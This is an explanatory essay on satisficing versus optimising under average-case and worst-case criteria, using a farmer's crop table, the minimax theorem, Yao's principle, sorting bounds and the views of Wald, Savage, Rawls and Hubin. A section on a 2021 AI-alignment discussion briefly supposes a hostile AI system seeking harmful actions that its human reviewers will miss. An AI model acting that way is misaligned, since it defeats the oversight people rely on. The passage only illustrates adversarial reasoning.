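# Satisficing versus optimising: why an acceptable worst case is harder to obtain than a good average

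## Four tasks: the best or the good enough, on average or in the worst case

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on things outside the chooser's control. One can judge such a choice by its average result, weighting each outcome by its probability, or by its worst possible result, however improbable. By either measure, optimising means looking for the best option, while satisficing means looking for any option that is good enough.

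One can look for the best option or a good enough one, and judge options by their average result or their worst. That makes four tasks, which differ a good deal in difficulty. The option with the best worst result usually exists, and in some problems it is easy to find. But there may be no option that is good enough in every circumstance, even when several are good enough on average. This happens in statistics, engineering, computer science and machine learning.

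### Payoffs, averages and worst cases

Suppose a farmer must plant one of three crops before knowing what the year's weather will be. The choice of crop is the decision, and the weather is the circumstance. Each pairing of crop and weather has a payoff, a number that is higher when the decision turns out better, and f(θ, x) is the payoff of decision θ in circumstance x. A year is ordinary with probability 0.90, dry with probability 0.09 and flooded with probability 0.01.

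| Crop | Ordinary year (0.90) | Dry year (0.09) | Flood year (0.01) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | −200 | 96.1 | −200 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 20 | 59.15 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The average column shows each crop's expected payoff, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Over a typical century, crop A earns 100 in each of ninety years, earns 90 in each of nine, and loses 200 in one, for a total of 9,610, or 96.1 a year. "Average case" will always mean the expected payoff under a stated probability distribution, that is, a list of circumstances with a probability for each. The average depends on that distribution, so if floods came one year in ten, replacing ordinary years, crop A's average would drop to 69.1.

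Crop A's worst case would stay at −200. The worst case of a decision is its lowest payoff over all the circumstances in the uncertainty set, which is the set of circumstances that a guarantee has to cover. It depends on which circumstances are in the set, not on their probabilities. If floods are removed from the set, crop A's worst case rises from −200 to 90. A worst-case figure therefore depends on someone's choice of set, much as an average depends on someone's choice of probabilities, and neither means much unless the reader knows that choice.

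The last thing to define is a threshold, τ (tau), the lowest payoff that counts as good enough. Suppose the farmer needs 50 a year to cover rent and living costs. A crop is acceptable on average if its expected payoff is at least 50, and acceptable in the worst case if its payoff is at least 50 in every circumstance in the uncertainty set. The average is a reasonable test for a farmer who can save in good years and borrow in bad ones, but a farmer who would lose the farm after a single missed payment needs the worst-case test.

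### Simon's satisficing

The word "satisficing" joins "satisfy" and "suffice". The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced it in 1956, though he had set out the idea in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. He wanted to explain how people and organisations decide when they cannot work out the optimum, because the calculation is too long or they lack the information. In the basic model, the decision-maker sets an aspiration level, looks through the options as they turn up, and takes the first one that reaches it. If none has reached it after a certain time, the decision-maker lowers the level and keeps looking.

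Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found this pattern among used-car dealers. Of the 628 dealers they studied, 97% relied on some form of satisficing to set prices. Most first priced a car in the middle of the range for comparable cars and, if it had not sold after 24 days, cut the price by about 3%. A dealer can do this without knowing the demand for a particular car, which a profit-maximising price would depend on.

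In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that a decision-maker who cannot optimise in the real world can either find the optimum for a simplified world or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought that neither approach was better in general. Both approaches count as satisficing in his sense, and both replace a task that is too hard with an easier one.

Satisficing can be harder than optimising when the aspiration level is above the best payoff available. Economists who model satisficing mathematically usually rule this out, on the grounds that it makes little sense to aspire to more than the optimum. Under that assumption, the best option is always satisfactory, so the satisficer has at least as many options to choose from as the optimiser. A car dealer can keep the assumption true by cutting the price, but the farmer cannot negotiate a lower rent. When something outside the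 decision fixes the threshold, it may be higher than every available payoff, and then the satisficing task has no solution while the optimising task still has one.

A standard trick turns any satisficing task into an optimising one by scoring each option 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not, then looking for the highest score. When at least one option is good enough, the top-scoring options are exactly the satisfactory ones. If no option is good enough, they all score 0 and tie for first place, and the search still returns an "optimal" answer. Only someone who checks the score will notice that the answer is useless. Jan Odhnoff, writing about business economics in 1965, called it a triviality that an optimal result can be unsatisfactory. This is trivial to prove, but easy to forget when a method is described only as optimal.

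### The four tasks worked through

With three crops and a threshold of 50, each task has a different answer. In the table below, E is the expected payoff over the circumstances and min is the lowest payoff over the uncertainty set.

| Task | What to find | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise for the average case | the θ with the highest E f(θ, x) | A |
| Satisfice for the average case | any θ with E f(θ, x) ≥ 50 | A or B |
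| Optimise for the worst case | the θ with the highest min f(θ, x) | C |
| Satisfice for the worst case | any θ with min f(θ, x) ≥ 50 | none |

To optimise for the worst case, the farmer finds the lowest payoff of each crop (−200, 20 and 30) and picks the crop whose lowest payoff is highest, which is C. Crop C is the min-max solution, and its worst-case payoff, 30, is the min-max value. The name comes from problems about losses, where one minimises the maximum loss (minimax), but the same rule applied to payoffs maximises the minimum payoff (maximin). A min-max solution usually exists. It always does when the list of options is finite, but with infinitely many options the worst-case payoffs may approach a limit that no option reaches.

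The min-max value is also the highest threshold that anyone can guarantee with these crops. The farmer needs 50. Crop C has the best worst case of the three and still falls 20 short, so none of them solves the worst-case satisficing task. To solve it, the farmer needs a fourth crop, a lower rent or a shorter list of circumstances to guard against.

Crop C also fails the average test, since it returns 30 every year. It never pays the rent of 50, whereas crops A and B each pay it in 99 years out of 100. In a flood year, C's return is 10 better than B's and 230 better than A's, but this is no use to a farmer whose only concern is paying the rent, because none of the three crops covers it in that year. The maximin rule selects C because its minimum payoff is the highest of the three. The rule takes no account of the threshold, so it can select a crop that never pays the rent.

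Crop C passes the worst-case test if the threshold is 30 or lower, crop B if it is 20 or lower, and crop A only if the farmer can accept a loss of 200. On the average test, some crop passes at every threshold up to 96.1. So when the threshold is above 30 but no higher than 96.1, the farmer can satisfice on average but not in the worst case. Above 96.1, no crop passes either test.

These payoffs are invented, so they show only that such a combination can happen, not how often it does. If there were also a crop D that paid 55 whatever the weather, all four tasks would have solutions. D would be the min-max solution and acceptable in the worst case, but the farmer would earn 41.1 a year less on average by choosing it over A. Whether real problems look more like the table with crop D or without it depends on the options available and on how wide the uncertainty set is.

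### The exchange of 2021

A brief statement of the claim that satisficing and optimising differ in this way appeared in an online discussion among AI safety researchers. In December 2021 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a post titled *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their designers intend, and researchers in the field often argue from the assumption that something will go as badly as possible. Shlegeris thought that there were several distinct reasons for making this assumption and that he and his colleagues tended to confuse them.

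One reason is the presence of an opponent. If a hostile AI system is searching for a harmful action that its human reviewers will miss, it doesn't help that such actions are rare. Likewise, the farmer can't treat a flood as a one-in-a-hundred event if a rival controls the sluice gate. Shlegeris contrasted this with the process that trains an AI model. Training might produce a dangerous model but is not aimed at producing one, so what matters is how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, not whether a few exist. This is close to the difference between a worst case and an average, because the original probabilities are no longer a guide when there is an opponent.

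Another reason for making a pessimistic assumption, raised in the discussion under the post, is generality. Cryptographers who design a method of private communication assume an eavesdropper who reads every message, though they know that most messages have no such reader. The assumption is simple, and a method that works under it will also work in every milder situation, whereas a method built for mild situations may fail in harsh ones. Shlegeris added the condition that someone who reasons this way should be able to say that nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible.

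One commenter went further and suggested that worst-case assumptions are often radically easier to think about than realistic ones, since theorems about average cases tend to be painful to prove and to come later. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that this depends on the field. In machine learning, he wrote, anyone who assumes the worst will usually find that the problem cannot be solved, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning when the environment could be anything. He also argued that there is no single worst-case assumption, since one has to decide which part of the situation to treat as worst-case. David Dalrymple, who posts under the name davidad, drew the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. He considered worst-case problems of this kind too easy, because a brute-force search already does as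 well in the worst case as any method can, so making progress requires moving on to average cases, which are harder.

Steinhardt held that the worst case was impossible and Dalrymple that it was trivial, but Steinhardt was talking about satisficing and Dalrymple about optimising, and each had a point about his own task. Steinhardt granted in his next comment that finding the min-max solution might well be easier, but said that people care about finding an acceptable solution, and that in most cases the min-max solution will be "unacceptably bad". He added that any solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, since a minimum cannot exceed an average. Dalrymple agreed, and concluded that optimising for the worst case is usually easier than optimising for the average case, while satisficing for the worst case is necessarily harder than satisficing for the average case,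 and typically impossible in machine learning.

Dalrymple's formulation combines claims of different strength. "Necessarily" rests on the inequality Steinhardt mentioned. It holds in any field, provided that "harder" means that no more options pass the worst-case test than the average-case test, and that the average is taken over circumstances in the uncertainty set. It does not follow that a passing option takes more computation to find or more evidence to confirm. "Usually easier" is a generalisation from experience. Dalrymple's reason for it was that a single circumstance settles a decision's worst case, whereas every circumstance with a positive probability enters into the average. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to find that single circumstance. Steinhardt's "in most cases" is also a judgement, and it depends on where the threshold is set. It bears directly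 on Shlegeris's condition. Elsewhere in the thread, Steinhardt said that he expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem entirely impossible, although he was not against all of them and had written his doctoral thesis on the subject.

Another commenter replied to Steinhardt that good predictions in the worst case may be impossible even in principle, but that low regret in the worst case is a reasonable goal. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best option in a stated comparison class would have done in the same circumstances. If the comparison class is the farmer's three crops, crop A has no regret in ordinary and dry years but a regret of 230 in a flood year, when it loses 200 and C would have paid 30. The largest regret is 70 for crop C and 40 for crop B, both in an ordinary year, so B is the best of the three by this measure. However, B pays only 20 in a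 flood, which does not cover the rent of 50.

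## What the inequality between worst case and average proves

Dalrymple's "necessarily" rests on a very short proof. Let m be the worst case of a decision θ, so that θ pays at least m in every circumstance in the uncertainty set. Multiply each payoff by the probability p(x) of its circumstance and add up the results. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total is at least m:

E f(θ, x) = Σ p(x) f(θ, x) ≥ Σ p(x) m = m

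If the worst-case value m reaches the threshold, the average does too. So every decision acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average at the same threshold, whatever the probabilities. With infinitely many circumstances, an integral replaces the sum, and the argument is otherwise the same.

An acceptable worst case guarantees an acceptable average only if the distribution keeps all its probability inside the uncertainty set. If a farmer leaves floods out of the set, crop A's worst case meets a threshold of 80. But if floods come one year in ten, the crop averages only 69.1.

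A good average does not guarantee an acceptable worst case, and the gap between the two is often wide. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item as a pivot, separates the other items into those below it and those above it, and then does the same to each part. If it always takes the first item as the pivot, it needs about 11,300 comparisons on average to sort 1,024 items in random order. If the list is already in order, which is a worst case, it needs 523,776. For a user with a limit of 12,000 comparisons, quicksort is acceptable on average but far exceeds the limit in the worst case.

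An average under one distribution therefore gives little information about the worst case. The averages under all distributions together determine it, because one of those distributions gives probability 1 to the decision's worst circumstance. So a decision is acceptable in the worst case only if it is acceptable on average under every distribution. A weaker requirement is that each distribution has some decision that is acceptable on average, which may differ between distributions. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two requirements are equivalent.

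### The minimax theorem

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, and a thief will try one of them. The guard scores 100 for watching the right door and 0 for watching the wrong one. If the thief picks the front door with probability p, watching the front averages 100p and watching the back averages 100(1 − p). At least one of these averages is 50 or more, so a guard who knows p can always choose a door that meets a threshold of 50 on average. If the guard doesn't know p, neither door has an acceptable worst case, because either could be the wrong one and score 0.

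The guard can solve this by tossing a coin. Whichever door the thief tries, the guard is there half the time, for an expected payoff of 50. But no randomised strategy can guarantee an average of 60. One distribution of the thief's choices is enough to prove this, because if the thief also tosses a coin, every strategy averages exactly 50. Even a guard who knows the thief's habits can average 60 only if the thief picks one of the doors with probability at least 0.6.

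John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this pattern is general. Suppose there are finitely many options and circumstances, and the chooser may randomise. Then the following two numbers are equal:

- the highest expected payoff that the chooser can guarantee in every circumstance;
- the average payoff of the best option under the distribution that makes this average lowest.

The first number can't exceed the second, by the inequality above, and von Neumann proved that they are equal. A chooser who may randomise can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of τ exactly when, for every distribution over the circumstances, some option averages at least τ. If the chooser can't guarantee τ, there is a distribution under which every option averages less than τ. For the farmer who needs 50, it is the one in which a flood is certain. No crop pays more than 30 in a flood, so drawing lots between crops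 would not help.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended the result to many problems with infinitely many options. His conditions apply to the set of decisions, the set of circumstances and the payoff:

- Both sets are convex, which means that any blend of two members is also a member. At least one of them is compact, which for ordinary sets of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary.
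- In each circumstance, the decisions that reach any given payoff form a convex set, so a blend of two good enough decisions is good enough. For each decision, the circumstances that hold the payoff down to any given level also form a convex set.
- The payoff is upper semicontinuous in the decision and lower semicontinuous in the circumstance. Roughly, if the payoff jumps as the decision varies, the decision at the jump gets the higher value, and if it jumps as the circumstance varies, the circumstance at the jump gets the lower value.

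Sion gave an example to show that the last condition matters. The decision and the circumstance are both numbers from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the decision is below ½ and the circumstance is 0, or if the decision is at least ½ and the circumstance is 1. Otherwise it is 1. No single decision guarantees more than 0, but for every circumstance some decision yields 1. The example has the same structure as the guard and thief problem, and a coin toss between a number below ½ and one above it guarantees an expected payoff of ½. In some other problems with infinitely many options, even randomising leaves a gap.

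The guard needs a coin because one person can't stand at both doors, but Sion's conditions also cover choices that can be divided without randomising. If one business pays 100 in sun and 0 in rain, and another pays the reverse, an investor can put half the money into each and collect 50 in either weather.

### What a randomised guarantee leaves out

The guard's 50 is an average over the guard's own coin tosses. On any one night the payoff is 100 or 0, so a coin doesn't help a guard who needs 50 every night. The guard can be sure of reaching the threshold only if every option the coin might select is already acceptable in the worst case, and then the guard doesn't need the coin.

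The guarantee also fails if the thief can see the coin before choosing a door, because the guard then always scores 0. *Can noise have power?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reprints an exchange on this point between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "in the worst case" for algorithms that use random numbers. He thought it would be more accurate to speak of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in one's mind except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description. He said computer scientists assume such an opponent because they don't presume to know which inputs the world will supply, not because they think one exists.

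Yudkowsky and Aaronson agreed about the mathematics. Randomising never helps under a fixed distribution, because the average over several strategies cannot be better than the best of them. They disagreed about how often anyone knows the distribution. Yudkowsky held that once you know it, you should use it and stop assuming the worst. Aaronson answered that this was "an enormous 'once'", since programmers usually have only a vague idea of what a typical input will look like.

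### Least favourable priors and Yao's principle

Statisticians use the same theorem to find the best estimate they can guarantee. In Abraham Wald's 1950 theory, a decision is a rule for turning data into an action, and the circumstance is the unknown state of the world. Wald measured a rule by its risk in each state, meaning its mean loss over all possible samples, as Manski and Tetenov explain in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023). A prior is a probability distribution over the states, and averaging a rule's risk over a prior gives its Bayes risk. The least favourable prior, which corresponds to the thief's coin, is the one that makes the lowest achievable Bayes risk as high as possible.

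To find a minimax rule, a statistician can guess the least favourable prior, work out the best rule for it, and check whether that rule's maximum risk equals its Bayes risk. If it does, no other rule has a lower maximum risk. Any other rule's maximum risk is at least as high as its Bayes risk under that prior, because a worst case is never better than an average, and that Bayes risk is at least as high as the best rule's.

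Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and the loss is the squared error. The obvious estimate is the proportion of heads. The minimax estimate adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails, so 60 heads give 65/110, or about 0.59. Its root-mean-square error is 0.045 whatever the true chance of heads, while the obvious estimate has an error of 0.050 if the coin is fair. The minimax estimate also has the lowest Bayes risk for a particular prior centred on ½, and since its risk is the same in every state, its maximum risk equals its Bayes risk. An analyst who can tolerate an error of 0.047 can therefore use it, but no rule is acceptable to an analyst who needs 0.040. Every rule has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.045 under that prior, and its worst case can't be lower than that average.

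These figures are also averages, but over samples, and an unlucky run of tosses can produce a much larger error. Wald's theory treats luck in the sample the same way as luck in the decision-maker's own randomising, which can be seen as an extra piece of data. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to judge rules only by their mean loss. They also compare rules by quantiles, such as the loss that a rule stays below in 95% of samples.

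In computer science, the options are algorithms, the circumstances are inputs, and the payoff is higher when the algorithm takes fewer steps. Yao (1977), in *Probabilistic computations*, used von Neumann's theorem to show that the best randomised algorithm takes as many steps in expectation on its worst input as the best deterministic algorithm takes on average under the hardest distribution of inputs.

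*Can noise have power?* gives the example of a program that has three bits, of which either one or two are 1s, and has to find out which by reading as few as possible. If the first two bits it reads are the same, it can stop. A program that reads in a fixed order will have to read all three on some inputs. If it picks the order at random, the first two bits match with probability ⅓ on every input, so it reads 2⅔ bits on average. If all six possible inputs are equally likely, every non-random program averages at least 2⅔ bits, so by Yao's principle no randomised program can guarantee a lower average on every input. Aaronson's own example had n bits, of which either a third or two thirds were 1s. The saving there is far larger, since a random sample of fixed size will usually give the right answer however large n is, but the program has a small chance of error.

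Choosing pivots at random does the same for quicksort. Sorting 1,024 items then takes an expected 11,300 or so comparisons for any starting order, even if the list is already sorted, although a very unlucky run could still take 523,776. Some randomised methods guarantee more than a low expected number of comparisons. *Near-Optimal In-Place Sorting* (2026) describes one that stays close to the minimum number on any input, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

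### How satisficing can be harder than optimising

Dalrymple's conclusion can look contradictory. If optimising for the worst case is easy, satisficing should be easy too, because anyone who has found the min-max solution and its worst-case payoff only has to compare that payoff with the threshold.

Conversely, a reliable test for whether some decision meets a given threshold in the worst case can be used to find the min-max value. Suppose that payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 100. One can test 50 first, then about 75 if the answer is yes or about 25 if it is no, and keep halving the range. Seven tests are enough. Apart from these repetitions, finding the min-max value and testing a threshold take about the same amount of work.

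As with the farmer's crops, the same work may give the optimiser an answer but leave the satisficer without one. In this sense, satisficing for the worst case is harder, even when both tasks are quick.

Proving that no procedure can meet a limit is sometimes most of the work, as in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026). A single procedure that always finishes within 28 comparisons shows that 28 are enough, but showing that 27 are too few requires ruling out every procedure that might do it in 27. Counting helps, because d comparisons with two outcomes each can lead to at most 2^d different endings, though a simple count can give too low a bound. For example, the smallest of four items could be any of the four, so the count allows for two comparisons, but three are needed because each comparison rules out at most one item. The paper develops stronger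 counts, which let a computer search discard a partial procedure as soon as its remaining comparisons are provably too few.

### An acceptable worst case and the best average

An acceptable worst case is not necessarily harder to obtain than the best possible average. With the farmer's crops and a threshold of 20, crops B and C are acceptable in the worst case, and crop A has the best average. Neither set of crops contains the other, so the nesting argument does not apply. A best average may not even exist. If decision number k yields 100 − 100/k in every circumstance, decision 2 guarantees 50, but no decision is the best because the next one always yields more.

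Sorting is a practical counterexample. Merge sort, which is taught in introductory courses, splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. It never needs more than 9,217 comparisons for 1,024 items, and no method that works by comparing items can guarantee fewer than 8,770. This lower limit comes from counting the possible orders of the list and is roughly n log₂ n − 1.4427n for n items. *Near-Optimal In-Place Sorting* notes that it also applies to the average number of comparisons.

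Finding the method with the lowest average is much harder. The table gives the number of comparisons for a list of eight items. MergeInsertion, which Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, compares the items in pairs, sorts the larger items, and then inserts the smaller ones in an order chosen to keep the number of comparisons per insertion low.

| Method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
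| Merge sort | 15.73 | 17 |
| MergeInsertion | 15.46 | 16 |
| Lowest possible | 15.38 | 16 |

MergeInsertion has the best possible worst case for eight items but not the best average. Its average is also hard to work out for longer lists. In *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion* (2019), Stober and Weiß wrote that its worst case was well understood but little was known about its average. They computed the exact average for lists of up to 148 items and proved that in general it is at most about n log₂ n − 1.4005n. Finding the lowest possible average also requires considering every possible method.

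A nearly optimal average can be achieved for long lists, and only the exact minimum for a given length remains difficult. In *On the asymptotic complexity of sorting*, Sergeev gave a method whose excess over the lower limit, per item, shrinks towards zero as the list grows. This holds in the worst case, and therefore on average too.

The exact minimum is also hard to find for the worst case. With 16 items, merge sort meets a limit of 49 comparisons, and MergeInsertion meets a limit of 46. The counting argument does not rule out a method that needs at most 45, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) showed by exhaustive computer search that none exists. The difficulty of a sorting problem therefore depends mostly on how close the target is to the best possible result. Merge sort is easy to find because 49 is a lenient limit, and a fair comparison between worst case and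 average would have to set equally demanding targets for both.

### Four senses of "harder"

Calling one of these tasks harder than another can be a claim about existence (whether any decision passes at all), computation, data or checking. The inequality settles only the question of existence.

Computation means finding a decision that passes, or showing that none exists. The worst case can require less computation than the average, for the reason Dalrymple gave. A carpenter building a shelf for loads of up to 50 kg can find its greatest sag by considering only the heaviest load. In other problems, finding the worst circumstance itself takes a long search.

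Data means the number of observations needed before choosing. The carpenter can work out the greatest sag from the 50 kg limit, without any record of past loads. If past harvests are the farmer's only source of information, finding the worst case may take more than fifty years of records. When floods come in one year out of a hundred, there is a 60% chance that fifty years of records contain none. From records without a flood, the farmer would estimate crop A's average at about 99, close to the true 96, but its worst case at 90, when it is really −200.

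Checking means confirming that a proposed decision passes. A single bad circumstance refutes a claim about the worst case, but confirming the claim requires covering every circumstance. Sixteen items can start in about 21 trillion orders. A short proof covers all of them for merge sort. Without such a proof, someone would have to test a sorting program on every order to be sure of its worst case, while a few thousand random orders would give a good estimate of its average.

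## Why the option with the best worst case can be unacceptable

A sample of past cases gives a good estimate of an average only if future cases will come from the same source. Often nobody knows whether they will, or there are no past cases, and then there are no probabilities with which to calculate an average. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald wrote that the minimax solution seems, in general, a reasonable choice when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. He also studied minimax solutions because they helped him prove theorems about other decision rules.

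Applied to payoffs, Wald's rule is the maximin rule, which selects crop C for the farmer without weather records. Under this rule, a farmer who has no idea of the odds plants the same crop as one who is certain of a flood, even though their states of knowledge are very different.

The American statistician Leonard Savage discussed the rule with Wald and knew of no published argument for it. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he offered a limited defence of his own. He imagined a challenger who knows, from long experience or a broker's tip, that another option is better. Savage would answer that the most he can lose by his own choice is a known and modest amount, and that the challenger cannot say the same of the alternative. This defence works only if the amount is in fact modest.

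Savage thought that it often would be, because observations can be cheap compared with what is at stake. Suppose Peter is sure that 55% of a large electorate voted for a proposal, Paul is sure that 55% voted against it, and they have to place one joint bet on the result. If they toss a coin, each thinks they have an even chance of betting wrongly. If they instead agree to look at 1,001 randomly drawn ballots and bet with the majority of that sample, each puts the chance of betting wrongly at only about 0.0008. Both men can then accept the bet without changing their minds about the electorate.

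### When one bad circumstance decides everything

Suppose the farmer adds war to the uncertainty set, since a war could destroy any crop, with a loss of 300 for each of the three. Every crop now has a worst case of −300, so Wald's rule cannot rank them, although their payoffs in other years have not changed. Some versions of the rule break such ties by comparing the next-worst payoffs, and under these the farmer would again choose crop C.

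A near-tie is a bigger problem. If crop C lost 299 in a war while the others lost 300, the rule would select C because of that one unit, even if C earned nothing in peacetime.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found a statistical problem with this structure, and Savage used it in his discussion of the rule. A forecaster watches many tosses of a coin that may be biased and then states a probability q that the next toss will be heads. The fine is (1 − q)² if it lands heads and q² if it lands tails. The worst case is a fair coin, for which the expected fine is at least 0.25 whatever the forecaster says. The fine for saying ½ is exactly 0.25 with any coin, and every other policy has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. So a forecaster who follows Wald's rule says ½ even after seeing 990 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.99, saying 0.99 would cut the expected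 fine to about 0.01.

### Refusing useful information

The forecaster ignores the available evidence. Savage thought this absurd, and gave the everyday example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective, so under Wald's rule you throw it away.

Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder, but also passes one defective ladder in a thousand. Someone who relies on the test gains 1 instead of losing 1 when the ladder is sound. When it is defective, the expected loss is 1.009 instead of 1. Because of that extra 0.009, the rule still requires throwing the ladder away, whatever the test shows. Even with an infallible test, the two policies would only tie under the rule.

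Choosing the option with the best worst case can mean rejecting even an infallible test if the test costs something. Suppose a landowner does not know whether there is oil under a field. Leasing out the drilling rights pays 10 if there is oil and 0 if there is none. Drilling without a survey gains 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there is none. A survey costs 1 and settles the question, so a landowner who buys it and drills only if there is oil ends up with 99 if there is oil and −1 if there is none. Leasing has the best worst case, because the landowner cannot end up with less than 0.

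| Choice | Dry field | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Lease without a survey | 0 | 10 |
| Survey, then drill if there is oil | −1 | 99 |
| Drill without a survey | −50 | 100 |

The best worst case is 0, so a landowner who follows Wald's rule declines the survey. But the survey has a better average than the lease whenever the chance of oil is more than 1 in 90, and any landowner who can afford to lose 1 can buy it.

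Savage's remedy was to apply the rule to regret instead of payoffs, which favours the survey here because its greatest regret is only 1. He noted that in Wald's own typical problems the best action in each state has zero loss, so the two versions agree. But Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports Giovanni Parmigiani's 1992 suggestion that people who minimise their greatest regret may also ignore extensive information.

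Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak had criticised the regret version much earlier, in a chapter of the 1954 book *Decision Processes*. Patrick Suppes summarised the chapter in his *Review of Thrall, Combs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes*. Radner and Marschak used a bet on a coin of unknown bias, placed after an odd number of tosses, to show that minimising the greatest regret can lead to counterintuitive choices. They made the same criticism of Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which scores each option by a weighted mixture of its best and worst payoffs. Wald's rule is the special case that puts all the weight on the worst payoff.

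In the same book, John Milnor listed properties that a rule for choosing without probabilities should have. He showed that each of the main candidates (Wald's rule, Hurwicz's, Savage's, and the rule of treating every circumstance as equally probable) lacks at least one of them. An objection to Wald's rule is therefore not enough to establish one of its rivals.

### The price of protection

Full protection against the worst case can mean giving up nearly all the benefit of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* repeats an example of this by the American philosopher John Rawls. One option gives either 0 or n, the other gives either 1/n or 1, and nobody knows the odds. If n is 1,000, someone who follows Wald's rule gives up the chance of 1,000 to be sure of at least 0.001.

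The economist John Harsanyi gave a more familiar example in 1975. Someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. A dull job is better than death, so Wald's rule selects the New York job, whether the plane crashes once in a hundred flights or once in a hundred million. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

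An option that risks death can have the better average even when death is given enormous weight. Suppose the traveller values the Chicago job at 100, the New York job at 20 and death at minus one million. Chicago has the better average as long as fewer than about one flight in 12,500 crashes.

Harsanyi's example includes the plane crash but assumes that nobody dies in New York, and under that assumption the rule leads to a bad choice. If the uncertainty set also includes being hit by a taxi in New York, both jobs have death as their worst case, and the rule cannot choose between them.

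Ignoring probabilities can also mean accepting larger losses elsewhere in return for very little protection against the worst case. Savage compared two estimates of a coin's chance of heads, the plain proportion and the minimax estimate, with its imaginary extra tosses. After 100,000 tosses of an exactly fair coin, the plain proportion's mean squared error is only 0.64% greater than the minimax estimate's. Once the true chance of heads is more than about 0.04 away from ½, the plain proportion is the better estimate, and at 0.6 its advantage is already 3.5%. Most people would not be confident enough that the coin is nearly fair to prefer the minimax estimate. Savage took this as confirmation that the minimax rule was "at best a rule of thumb".

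### Rawls's conditions

Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most choices, but he relied on it for choosing the principles of a just society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, including their class, talents and religion. The decision is a set of principles, and the circumstances are the positions in society that a person might occupy.

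Rawls compared two main candidates. His own principles guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate social minimum. Under the principle of utility, a society aims for the highest total or average well-being, and may sacrifice some people's liberties to reach it. He argued that people behind the veil should compare the worst positions under each, and so choose the guarantees. This reasoning is sound, he said, when three conditions hold:

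- There is no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- The maximin choice guarantees a minimum that the chooser can live with, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities played only a minor role, and that the crucial points were the tolerable minimum and the intolerable alternatives. If the threshold τ is the least that a person can live with, these two points mean that the min-max solution reaches τ in every circumstance and every other option falls below it in at least one. Optimising and satisficing for the worst case then select the same option, because only that one is acceptable.

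The farmer who needs 50 cannot use Rawls's argument, because crop C pays only 30. If the rent fell to 30, crop C would cover it every year, while crops A and B would fall short in a flood. But the argument also requires the farmer to care little about the difference between 30 and 100, and few farmers would.

*Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin, 1980) examines how much depends on this last requirement. The table below adapts a payoff table by Rawls. The first figure in each cell is an amount of goods such as income, and the figure in brackets is Hubin's illustration of what that amount might be worth to someone who needs 5 and cares little about having more.

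| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −7 (−7) | 8 (5.3) | 12 (5.7) |
| Q | −8 (−8) | 7 (5.2) | 14 (5.9) |
| R | 5 (5) | 6 (5.1) | 8 (5.3) |

Maximin selects R. By the bracketed values, someone who chooses R gives up at most 0.6 and may avoid a loss of 12 or 13. This argument states no probabilities, but Hubin pointed out that it assumes circumstance 1 is not negligibly improbable. On the amounts of goods alone, R is certain to have the best average only if circumstance 1 has a probability of at least about 32%. On the bracketed values, about 4.4% is enough. If the probability were one in a million, Q could still have the better average.

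Hubin doubted that anyone values income in this way. Most Americans already had more than any reasonable minimum, he wrote, but they still regarded a raise of $5,000 as significantly better than one of $500. One could set the minimum so high that further gains would matter little, but then perhaps no set of principles could guarantee it to everyone. A low minimum is easier to guarantee, but people will want much more than it provides. A different decision rule cannot remove this difficulty, because it does not change the possible outcomes of any option.

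The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a different rule, which is to secure a tolerable minimum for everyone and then maximise utility. This combines satisficing for the worst case with optimising for the average. Hubin compared option R with another that yields 4, 22 and 36 in the three circumstances. If 4 is enough to live on, Hare's rule can favour the new option, while maximin still selects R because its worst case is one unit better. For the farmer with a threshold of 20, Hare's rule selects crop B over crop C because both are acceptable and B has the better average.

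### Harsanyi's reply and the defence of Rawls

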